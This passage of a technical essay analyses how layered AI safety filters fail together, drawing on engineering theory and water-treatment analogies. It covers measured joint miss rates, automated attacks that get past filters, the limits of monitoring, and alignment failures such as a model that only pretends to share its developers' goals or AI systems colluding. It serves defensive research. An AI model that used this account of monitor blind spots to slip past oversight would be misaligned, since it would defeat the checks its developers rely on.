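John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (described in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, 2001). Groups of three versions that voted on the output were still about ten times more reliable on average than single versions, although some single versions were more reliable than some of the groups.

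Majority voting would help the AI filters in the example much less. If the system blocked an item only when at least two of the three filters flagged it, it would miss 91% of the difficult tenth and 9.3% of all harmful items, hardly better than one filter's 10%. With five filters voting, the overall miss rate would rise to 9.6%, because a larger vote is even more likely to be wrong on items that most filters miss. Serial blocking avoids this because a single flag is enough to block an item.

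### Making designs differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. For two filters built by different methods, the result is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' average miss rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of missing a particular item. The covariance is positive if items that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair misses fewer items than two independent filters would.

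For example, suppose that half of all harmful items are long documents and half are short messages. One filter misses 2% of the documents and 18% of the messages, while the other misses 18% of the documents and 2% of the messages. Each misses 10% overall, but the pair misses 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, compared with 1% for independent filters. If both filters instead missed 2% of the documents and 18% of the messages, the pair would miss 1.6%.

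Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They mentioned one experiment that produced a negative covariance, but called the case rather contrived. They expected most pairs of methods to have a positive covariance, but thought two equally reliable but different methods would still do better than one method used twice. If the second method is much less reliable, that can cancel out the benefit of using different methods.

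The benefit of adding a second filter therefore depends on whether it misses different items from the first, which may have little to do with how different the two look. A probe and a guard model trained on the same examples may miss the same requests, while two guard models of the same design could complement each other better if their developers trained them on different kinds of harm.

### What a second filter still adds

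Developers can also describe the overlap between two filters with a correlation, which they can estimate by running both on the same harmful items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same items. For two filters that each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful items, the formula gives:

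| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by the first filter | Of these, caught by the second | Missed by both | Total log reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 63 | 37 | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | 100 | 32 | 68 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |

The difficult tenth in the earlier example produces a correlation of 0.64, but the second filter still catches almost a third of what the first one missed. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second filter reduces the harm that gets through whenever it blocks anything the first one admits. However, a developer who accepted its false alarms and computing costs because they expected it to catch 90 more items would find that it catches only 32.

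The correlation ρ between two filters' misses is hard to compare across pairs of filters, because it can reach 1 only if both filters have the same miss rate. If one filter misses 10% and the other 2%, ρ can't exceed 0.43, and at that value the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses. If both filters miss 10%, then at the same ρ the second catches about half of what the first misses. The joint miss rate, the share that both filters miss, is a better basis for comparison.

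The formula also assumes that both filters check the same item, so it doesn't apply directly if one of them rewrites a prompt before passing it on. For three or more filters, the correlations between pairs are not enough to work out how often all of them miss.

In an escalation cascade, a harmful item gets through if either filter misses it, so fewer get through when both filters miss the same items. If each filter misses 10% of harmful items, the cascade lets through 19% of them when the misses are independent and 13% when their correlation is 0.64. Overlapping false alarms, however, increase the number of harmless items blocked, because the cascade blocks the items that both filters flag.

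Retraining can raise the correlation without making the stack worse. Suppose both filters, which each miss 10% of items, stop missing any outside the difficult tenth. Each filter's miss rate falls to 8.2% and the correlation rises from 0.64 to 0.80, but the joint miss rate barely changes, from 6.76% to 6.72%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. Retraining the filters on the difficult tenth would help much more. Halving just one filter's misses there would cut the joint miss rate from 6.76% to 3.40%.

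## Joint failures measured in stacks of AI filters

Layering safeguards is standard advice for protecting language models, but Alotaibi and Ahmed knew of no earlier study that had measured whether any pair of them fails on different inputs. Their study tested filters against automated attacks. A second study, from October 2026, used prepared examples and no attacker, so its results are easier to interpret.

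### Rules and judges on the same actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a company's database in a single step, so developers often use filters to check each action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such filters on 1,119 examples of agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One filter was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The other four were general-purpose chat models, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, instructed to judge whether each action was safe.

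| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The same judge appears in both rows. It missed 59 dangerous actions, of which the rules caught 52 and the second judge caught 30. By the correlation formula given earlier, the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.43, while the correlation between the first judge's misses and the rules' misses is about zero. This makes sense because the rules match strings of characters, while the judges respond to what an action would do.

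Seven joint misses are too few to prove that rules and judges fail independently. For three of the four rule–judge pairs, Yang's statistical test couldn't have confirmed independence even if the misses had been exactly uncorrelated. The difference between the two kinds of pair is better supported, because it reappeared when Yang collected the Anthropic models' verdicts again under different conditions, although the individual miss rates changed considerably.

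### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts joint miss rates into "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent filters, each as good as the average filter in the stack, that would give the measured joint miss rate. In log reductions:

equivalent layers = log reduction of the whole stack ÷ average log reduction of its filters

Two judges: 1.286 ÷ 0.977 = 1.32

Rules and one judge: 1.903 ÷ 0.925 = 2.06

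The second judge therefore added only about a third of the log reduction it achieves alone. If a regulator gave credit for AI filters, this would be a reason to give the second judge a third of its credit and the rules full credit, at least for actions like these.

The filters could also refer an action to a person for review, which counts as a catch only if someone is there to review it. OpenAI's judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Counting those as misses raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%, which moves it from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one. The following results count referrals as misses.

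| Stack | Missed by every filter, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Value if misses overlapped completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Rules combined with any one judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of examples, and pairing it with another judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

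The last column is needed because the formula gives exactly 1 for complete overlap only when the filters have equal miss rates. If one filter misses 50% of harmful items, another misses 5%, and the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one does, the stack still misses 5%. The weaker filter has contributed nothing, yet the formula gives 1.6 layers.

### What a filter adds to the others

A filter's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value in a stack. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But of the actions that three judges had missed, the larger rule set caught exactly the same ones as the smaller set. Nearly all the pack's gains came from one set of examples, and all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. A treatment plant would likewise gain little from improving one stage's removal of microbes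 that another stage already removes.

To compare additional filters fairly, Yang added each one to every possible panel of three judges and totaled the dangerous actions it caught that the panel had missed, counting an action once for each panel that missed it. The original rules caught 86, a fourth judge caught 22, and a crude list of 50 patterns caught nine, even though the list missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone.

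A set of rules may not be enough in areas it wasn't written for. On a set of examples covering cloud accounts, databases and other areas outside the default rules, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%), compared with about 6% on the other two sets. The 6% figure is optimistic because Yang's project had tuned the rules on one of those sets and patched them after finding gaps with the other. Stacks of rules and a judge did better than pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on one of the familiar sets, but in only one of 12 on the unfamiliar set. A filter that misses half of the dangerous actions provides only a 0.3 log reduction, even if its failures are independent of those of the other filters.

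Yang also ran the rules and three judges on 558 pieces of risky code collected by another research team. Every filter missed most of them, and the misses of the rule–judge pairs were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-zero correlation in the main results may therefore be partly due to using examples from the same project as the rules.

Other evidence on rules is also mixed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text that a model reads. The best detector changed from one test setting to another. Adding a score for rule-like warning signs, such as an attempt to override earlier instructions, improved the learned detectors modestly and only in some settings.

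### Three questions about seven filters

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven filters around Vicuna-7B and repeated the work on Llama 2, both open models from 2023. The filters included a guard model, two probes and several simpler checks. For each of 100 harmful topics, an automated search looked for a prompt that would produce a harmful answer, with three separate runs against each filter.

The researchers point out that "do these filters fail together?" can mean three things: whether two filters fail on the same topics when an attacker prepares a separate prompt for each, whether both let through the same prompt (which the correlation formula describes), or how often attacks on the complete stack succeed. Two filters might both fail on a topic, but with different prompts, each of which the other would have caught. The answer to one question can therefore be a poor guide to the others.

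By topic, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model. Successes in repeated searches with no filter also correlated with each other, at 0.62 on average, because some topics are easier to get Vicuna to answer. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. The correlations between repeat runs varied from 0.56 to 0.66, and the typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so the study couldn't show that any pair shared a weakness beyond what the repeat runs had in common. It didn't show independence either, since 0.6 is far from zero.

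In the test on identical prompts, two of the filters had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Two others blocked only 7 and 30, while the guard model blocked 786. Filters that block nothing will always agree, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including a run without filters in any such comparison.

The researchers first estimated how the complete stack would perform from the tests of each filter alone. They counted an attack as successful only on topics where every filter had failed, and a harmless prompt as refused if it was refused in any of those tests. They then tested the assembled stacks.

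| Stack | Result | Estimate from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six filters, no guard model | Attacks that succeeded | 47% | 57% |
| Six filters, no guard model | Harmless prompts refused | 56% | 82% |
| All seven filters | Attacks that succeeded | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| All seven filters | Harmless prompts refused | 60% | 83% |

Both kinds of estimate were too optimistic, although the 1.7% and 2.3% are too close to tell apart. The six-filter stack let through fewer attacks than its best single filter, which admitted 65%. But none of the four two-filter stacks tested did better than its stronger filter alone.

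Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse estimate, 14%. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time without any filter, so each rate already includes the model's own refusals, and multiplying counts those refusals six times. By that method, six filters that did nothing would appear to reduce the attack success rate from 74% to 16%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps between estimate and measurement to interactions between the filters, which is convincing for harmless prompts. The seven-filter stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that were not refused when each filter ran alone, and the result was the same in all three runs. Two of the filters change the prompt or the model's instructions, so the other filters receive different input in the stack than they did alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts.

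Chance could explain much of the gap for successful attacks. If two runs with no filter each succeeded on 74% of topics, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67% of topics. An estimate based on topics where both runs succeeded would therefore be seven points too low, even with no filters to interact. The gaps for the four two-filter stacks were seven to nine points.

The results also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the original search but 19% from a different kind of automated attack, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Against the other six filters, this smaller attack succeeded much less often than the original. A developer who had used only the original search would have greatly overestimated the guard model. The conclusion about pairs held under both attacks. In the smaller one, repeat runs had a correlation of 0.30,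 and the most correlated pair was only 0.03 higher.

### Errors shared across language models

Many guard models and judges are language models, so studies of language model errors are relevant to them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. Pairs of more accurate models also made matching mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

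Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from other models how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway.

For filters there is a bigger problem with this measure. A filter that must either flag or pass a harmful item has only one way of being wrong, so two filters that both miss it will always agree. What matters is whether they are wrong about the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391,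 which a standard formula converts into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

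The same pattern appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. AI-written programs, like the independently written ones that Knight and Leveson tested, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

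Serial blocking avoids part of this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Blocking an output when any one filter flags it can use that one correct answer, but it also causes more false alarms.

If Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy extends to guard models, upgrading two filters to newer models could make their misses overlap more. As with the retraining described earlier, the stack could still improve, but by less than expected from the filters' separate scores.

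### Training methods that fail under the same conditions

The model's own trained refusals are also a layer, and developers can train them in several ways. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, or methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend, and considered seven conditions under which such a technique might fail. These include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training.

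Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: feedback from people, feedback from another AI system, and supervision by a weaker model. Dung and Mai judge all three to be vulnerable to the same five conditions. The two that rely on AI systems for feedback share a sixth, collusion between those systems. Using all three together would therefore add little protection under most of these conditions.

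Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty. Together they would cover every condition except one, in which a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously from it. Nobody knows yet whether they would work well together in a leading model.

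These are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. Their table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but they write that the technique may be prone to both. Knowing that techniques share a weakness also doesn't give their joint miss rate, which depends on how likely each one is to fail when the condition occurs. The analysis is most useful for choosing which combinations to test.

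### Hard items or similar filters

Two filters can miss the same items because the items are difficult or because the filters work the same way. A developer needs to know which cause matters more, because replacing one filter with a different kind will probably help only if the filters are too similar. Three studies tried to separate the two causes, but they measured overlap differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

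| Study | How it measured difficulty | Share of overlap attributed to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna | How often attacks on the topic succeeded without filters | 71% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Llama 2 | Same | 34% |
| Yang, pairs of judges | How many other filters missed the item | 32–62% |
| Kohli | How much 100 people disagreed about the item | 7–34% |

Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of measure. Kohli's method could miss difficulty that all the models share, because the sentences people disagree about may not be the ones that confuse language models. Yang's method can mistake similarity between judges for difficulty, because an item that every judge gets wrong counts as difficult even if they all fail because they work alike. When Yang added the rules to the filters used for scoring difficulty, the estimate fell from 62% to 48% with referrals counted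 as misses, and from 54% to 32% with referrals counted as catches. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest a cleaner experiment that keeps the filters the same and changes the model they protect.

Neither of the two main studies tested a system like those that leading companies use. Alotaibi and Ahmed used small, three-year-old models and tested each kind of attack at only one budget, and most of their filters hardly worked under attack. Yang's judges are much more recent, but nobody was trying to get past them.

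Strong filters are also harder to study because they rarely fail. Attacks on unprotected Llama 2 succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 topics, and with so few successes, the correlation between repeat runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too much to serve as a baseline. The engineers who monitored a water-reuse plant for a year had the same problem. They saw no critical failures and had to simulate them.

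### Filters that do complement each other

Learned filters don't always fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs of filters on 344 requests that a model didn't consistently refuse, with thresholds set so that each pair together flagged at most 1% of 10,000 harmless requests. Two guard models, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, both missed 163 of the 344, against 149 predicted by independence, a difference small enough to be chance. gpt-oss-safeguard and another filter, Latent Guard, both missed 190, against 192 predicted.

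Selecting the requests may have helped, since removing those that the model always refuses leaves requests of more similar difficulty. Both pairs missed about half the requests, and the pair closer to independence missed more. Without the threshold adjustment, the two guard models would have missed only 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. A developer who compares a stack with a single filter at unchanged thresholds can therefore mistake the effect of extra false alarms for the benefit of a second filter's judgment.

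The best evidence for combining different kinds of filter comes from Anthropic's 2026 probe, which overlaps less with an external classifier than a second external classifier does. This is surprising because Anthropic trained the probe on the same kind of examples and used another external classifier's scores as labels. The probe and one external classifier together also stopped more recorded attacks than two external classifiers did. The probe's access to the protected model's activations seems to have mattered more than the shared training material.

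Anthropic chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks it reported results on, which would normally make the results look better than they should. Equal weights did almost as well for the combination of probe and classifier, so the effect is probably small. The use of recorded attacks creates more uncertainty, because people trying to get past this particular combination might have found weaknesses common to both filters.

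Probes don't always add this much. The better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the search prepared against it. That probe read a single layer of Vicuna, while Anthropic's read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's own tests, probes that read fewer layers let through more attacks.

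## Measuring what still gets through

Researchers could count joint misses in those studies because someone had labelled every test item in advance. Nobody labels the traffic of a working AI service, so its developer can't count what the filters let through. Water engineers can measure oxygen demand and suspended solids by sending a sample from the end of the treatment train to a laboratory. This doesn't work for pathogens in purified drinking water, so they need other evidence that a plant is removing them.

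### Too little water in the bottle

Sewage contains hundreds of kinds of pathogen, too many to test for separately, and a single organism can be enough to infect someone. Sample size is an even bigger obstacle. Laboratories can concentrate the pathogens from as much as 1,000 litres of water, but according to *Pathogen Reduction Crediting* (USC ReWater Center, 2024), their methods would have to be at least a thousand times more sensitive to confirm the levels that regulations specify.

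California's limit for *Cryptosporidium*, 0.00000014 oocysts per litre, is about one oocyst in 7 million litres. A 1,000-litre sample of water at the limit would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of containing an oocyst. Even at a hundred times the limit, nearly 99 samples in 100 would contain none. The limit for *Giardia* is looser, but a plant at that limit would still need about 150 such samples to find one cyst.

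Each sample can cost $1,000, and concentrating it may take a whole day before the test begins, so people would have drunk the water before the results came back.

### What engineers watch instead

Plants rely on the validation studies described earlier, in which researchers test each stage with resistant organisms. During these tests, the researchers also record a surrogate, which operators can measure continuously and which rises or falls with the removal of organisms. Engineers choose the surrogate based on how the stage works and set a limit for it.

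The rules for turning these tests into credit are deliberately conservative. In California, a stage is credited with no more logs than it achieved in 95% of its test results. For membranes used in American drinking water plants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional filtration toolbox components* bases the result on the worst module if researchers test fewer than 20. If they find no organisms in the filtered water, they must use the laboratory's detection limit as the concentration. The rule also limits how many organisms they may add, so no test can demonstrate more than 6.5 logs.

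Chlorine is a good example of a surrogate at work. It kills microbes by reacting with their membranes, proteins and genetic material, and the number it kills depends mainly on its concentration (C) and the contact time (T). Engineers multiply the two to get the CT value. A meter at the tank's outlet measures the chlorine that is left, and the flow rate gives the contact time, with a correction for water that takes a short cut through the tank. With invented figures:

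Contact time: 600 m³ ÷ 10 m³ per minute × 0.5 for short cuts = 30 minutes

CT: 1 mg per litre × 30 minutes = 30

Suppose each log of removal needs a CT of 10 and the tank provides a CT of 30, so it removes 3 logs. If a storm doubles the flow, the contact time halves and removal drops to 1.5 logs. The operator can see this within minutes, without testing for microbes.

Operators also measure temperature and acidity, and look up the removal in EPA tables. EPA calculated these by assuming that log removal rises in proportion to CT, which fails when some microbes are shielded or unusually resistant. It based the tables on hepatitis A virus and *Giardia*, but another virus found in sewage, coxsackievirus B5, is harder to kill. Chlorine has so little effect on *Cryptosporidium* that there is no table for it, and a perfect CT reading in Milwaukee would have given no warning of the outbreak.

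Membranes strain pathogens out, so operators check them for holes. In one common test, they take a unit out of service and apply air pressure to one side of the wet membrane. Surface tension keeps the air out of intact pores, so a rapid loss of pressure means that there is a leak. The federal rule requires a direct test of this kind on every unit, normally once a day, and the test must respond to holes as small as 3 micrometres, the size of the smallest *Cryptosporidium* oocysts. For pressure tests, it also gives a formula for the removal that the test can verify:

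verifiable logs = log₁₀ (Qp ÷ (VCF × Qbreach))

Qp is the flow of filtered water and Qbreach is the flow through the smallest leak that the test can reliably detect. VCF is the concentration of particles on the dirty side of the membrane, relative to the incoming water. Suppose that a unit filters 1,000 litres a minute, the smallest detectable leak passes 0.05 litres a minute, and particles are twice as concentrated on the dirty side:

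verifiable logs = log₁₀ (1,000 ÷ (2 × 0.05)) = 4

The formula assumes that water passing through the leak keeps all its particles and the rest of the water carries none. If the formula gives 4 logs of removal and the challenge test showed 6, the membrane gets credit for 4, because the rule uses the lower figure. These membranes usually get no credit for removing viruses, although researchers have measured some removal. A hole too small for the leak test to detect could still let a virus through.

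Between daily tests, a monitor checks the cloudiness of the filtered water at least every 15 minutes. If the cloudiness stays above 0.15 units for more than 15 minutes, the operator must run the direct test immediately. A filter unit that fails the test stays out of service until it has been repaired and passes. In Milwaukee, where cloudiness reached 1.7 units, staff were measuring it every eight hours.

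### No proof, no credit

California gives each surrogate a critical limit, a reading that shows whether the stage is under control. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen and Chemical Control Point Monitoring and Response*, a stage loses its credit if the monitor can't show that the stage is within its limit, "regardless of the cause", so the plant loses as many logs when a sensor breaks as when the stage itself does.

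A plant with exactly the 20 logs of virus removal required by the design rule drops to 16, the minimum, if it loses the reading from a 4-log stage, and it can keep running for a limited time. If it instead loses the reading from a 5-log stage, it drops to 15, and its control system must stop delivery automatically. The California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen Control* then requires the plant to notify the state and the water systems it supplies within 60 minutes of learning of the failure.

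A shut-off is useful only if the valve closes before the bad water reaches it. California therefore requires enough pipe or storage between each monitor and the valve to give the system time to take a reading, assess it and close the valve. If those steps take five minutes, one minute and two minutes, the fastest-moving tenth of the water must take at least eight minutes to reach the valve.

How quickly an operator must respond also depends on how many people use the system. Reynaert, Jahne and Sylvestre (2026), in *Monitoring Frequencies for On-Site Water Reuse*, modelled buildings that treat greywater, such as water from showers, and reuse it for toilets and laundry. They assumed a single treatment stage that fails completely up to four times a year. To keep the norovirus risk within the goal, the operator of a system serving 1,000 people would have to detect and deal with each failure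 in less than 500 seconds. With five people, the operator could take more than a day, because most of the time none of them has norovirus.

The same reasoning applies to a failed AI filter. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a service with a million conversations an hour will receive about 100 harmful ones during an hour's outage. A small company with 100 conversations a day would probably receive none in a week without its filter. However, Reynaert and colleagues assume that a sensor can detect the failure in time.

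AI developers can detect some failures easily. Software can record whether each filter ran and returned a verdict, and withhold the answer if any filter didn't. This would be a direct equivalent of California's rule, but every filter outage would interrupt the service. Many systems also display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user may read a paragraph before a filter can block it. Holding the text for a few seconds would serve the same purpose as California's extra pipe.

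### Whether AI filters have surrogates

A filter can return a verdict on every item and still get many wrong. To notice this, a developer needs a measurement that changes when the miss rate changes.

Confidence scores are the obvious candidate, because most classifiers already produce them. A sudden change in the scores, or in the share of traffic flagged, can reveal a fault. But a stable flag rate is weak evidence that a filter is still working. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 conversations in a million. Suppose 100 of the million are harmful and the system normally catches 95 of them. If it began catching only 50, the number of flags would fall from 500 to 455. Chance alone makes a count of 500 vary by about 44 in either direction, and shifts in what people ask about can add to that, so an operator could easily overlook the change.

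In principle, a classifier's risk scores could be used to estimate how many harmful conversations it allows. If the allowed conversations have an average risk score of 5 in a million, and the scores are accurate, then about five in every million are harmful. But checking the scores' accuracy would require measuring that same tiny rate directly, which is the difficulty the scores were meant to avoid. A new kind of attack that resembles harmless conversation will also get a low score, so the estimate would undercount it.

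Known test items work better. A developer could insert 1,000 labelled harmful prompts into each day's traffic, with safeguards to keep any answers from reaching users. If the filter normally misses 5% of them, the developer would expect about 50 misses a day, and a rise to 100 would be obvious the same day. In some membrane tests, operators similarly add a marker to the water and measure how much gets through.

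This kind of test is weaker for AI filters because the test prompts may not represent other prompts. A membrane with no hole larger than 3 micrometres will stop every rigid particle larger than that. Engineers can also rank organisms by their resistance to chlorine and test the most resistant ones, but nobody has a similar ranking for prompts. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested missed far more of one kind of automated attack than of the other, so testing with only one kind can make a filter look better than it is.

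Another possibility is to compare two filters on the same traffic. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting how many fish appear in both. If two filters catch harmful items independently, the same method estimates how many both missed:

missed by both ≈ (caught only by the first × caught only by the second) ÷ caught by both

Yang's 560 labelled dangerous actions make it possible to check this estimate against the true number:

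| Pair | Caught by only one filter | Caught by both | Estimated misses by both | Actual misses by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 52 and 68 | 433 | 8 | 7 |
| Two judges | 30 and 30 | 471 | 2 | 29 |

The estimate is close for the rules and a judge, whose misses were nearly uncorrelated. For the two judges, it is too low by a factor of about 15. They agreed on most actions, including some that both got wrong. Without labels, a developer wouldn't know which row described their own filters. In live traffic, someone would also have to confirm that the items each filter caught were harmful.

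These measurements can all detect some failures, but none can be converted into a miss rate as CT can be converted into logs, because we lack a causal law that connects the reading to the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on their experience with aircraft controls and other critical systems, where engineers show that a system meets its specification largely through "an understanding of how the implementation works in every circumstance". Bloomfield and Rushby think such understanding is seldom feasible for behaviour that a system has learned from examples.

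Water engineers also rely on experiments, and their tables can be wrong for an untested organism. But chlorine attacks different viruses through similar chemistry, so engineers can infer a good deal about other viruses from tests on a few resistant ones. Test results for a classifier are harder to generalize, because two prompts asking for the same dangerous information may have nothing in common that the classifier responds to.

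When a component is hard to verify, engineers usually add a guard that is easy to verify. This helps only partly with AI outputs, because most AI filters are themselves learned and so are also hard to verify. A hash list is an exception, since a developer can prove that it blocks every exact copy of a listed file, but such copies account for very little of the harm.

### Reading a random sample

Without a surrogate, a developer can still have people read some of what the filters allowed. The arithmetic is discouraging when harm is rare. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

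(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule used earlier to limit the credit a filter could get from a test. It also applies to water, so a clean 1,000-litre sample shows only that the water contains fewer than about 3 organisms per 1,000 litres.

In the earlier example, 100 of a million conversations are harmful. If one filter catches 95 of them and reviewers then read 10,000 of the conversations it allowed, their sample will contain 0.05 harmful conversations on average, so about 95% of such audits would find none. From a clean result, reviewers could conclude only that fewer than 300 in a million allowed conversations are harmful, and that limit is three times the rate before filtering. Even with the filter switched off, 37% of audits would find no harmful conversations.

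To show that fewer than 5 in a million conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read 600,000 of them and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, this would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers would also have to read many private conversations that have nothing wrong with them.

Large social media platforms use random samples to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking material. This works better for them because many kinds of violation are more common. If 10 views in 10,000 go to material that breaks a rule, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten of them, enough for a rough estimate. An AI developer could use the same method to estimate how often a chatbot insults people, but it would be almost useless for requests about biological weapons.

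Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed conversations contain four of the five misses. Reviewers who read them all would find those four, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably contain none. The fifth miss could have any lower score, so the developer would still have to sample some low-scoring conversations to estimate the total, and harm is hardest to find in those.

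### Mistakes in the labels

The people who review a sample also make mistakes. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless conversations as harmful, an audit of 10,000 will produce about 100 false findings, compared with an average of 0.05 real ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rate independently checked those findings, about one false finding would remain, which is still 20 times the average number of real ones. A raw count of labels is therefore nearly meaningless for rare harms, and auditors need to investigate every apparent finding carefully.

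Disagreement can be much more common than 1%. An independent annotator relabelled all 224 examples in the source material for one of Yang's three test sets and disagreed with the original label on 31, or 14%. The labels were allow, warn and block, so some of these disagreements were about severity. The project discarded all 31, which made the labels cleaner but probably made the test easier, since the disputed examples were likely among the hardest to judge.

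Labelling errors also limit the removal a test can demonstrate. If 1% of the items labelled harmful are harmless, a perfect filter will allow them and appear to miss 1%. Its measured removal would be 2 logs, however many items the test contained. Demonstrating 3 logs would require fewer than one wrong label in 1,000.

A language model could review far more conversations than people can, at lower cost. But if it resembles the filters it is checking, it will tend to approve the same harmful items. The filter's log can't be used to identify misses either, because it records them as ordinary approvals. A developer may learn of a miss only from a user's complaint, an outside researcher or a police investigation, much as Milwaukee learned of its outbreak from school absences.

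AI developers have one advantage over water engineers, who can't retest water that people have already drunk. If developers keep their traffic, they can run a better filter on it months later and find some of what the old one missed. This can show how large the problem was and provide examples for training, though it can't undo the harm.

### Thirteen findings against two

Red-teaming gets around the rarity of harmful outputs by paying people to try to produce them. In Anthropic's campaigns, described earlier, participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Anthropic describes the exchange classifier's rate as 2.2 times lower.

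The smaller number of findings could easily be luck. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 findings would have had a 24.5% chance of falling in that campaign, which would have had 3.7 on average. The chance of two or fewer is:

None: 1.5%

One: 7.1%

Two: 16.3%

Total: 25%

About a quarter of the time, therefore, chance alone would make the new design look at least this much better. The plausible range for each design's rate is wide:

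| Design | Findings | Rate per million queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
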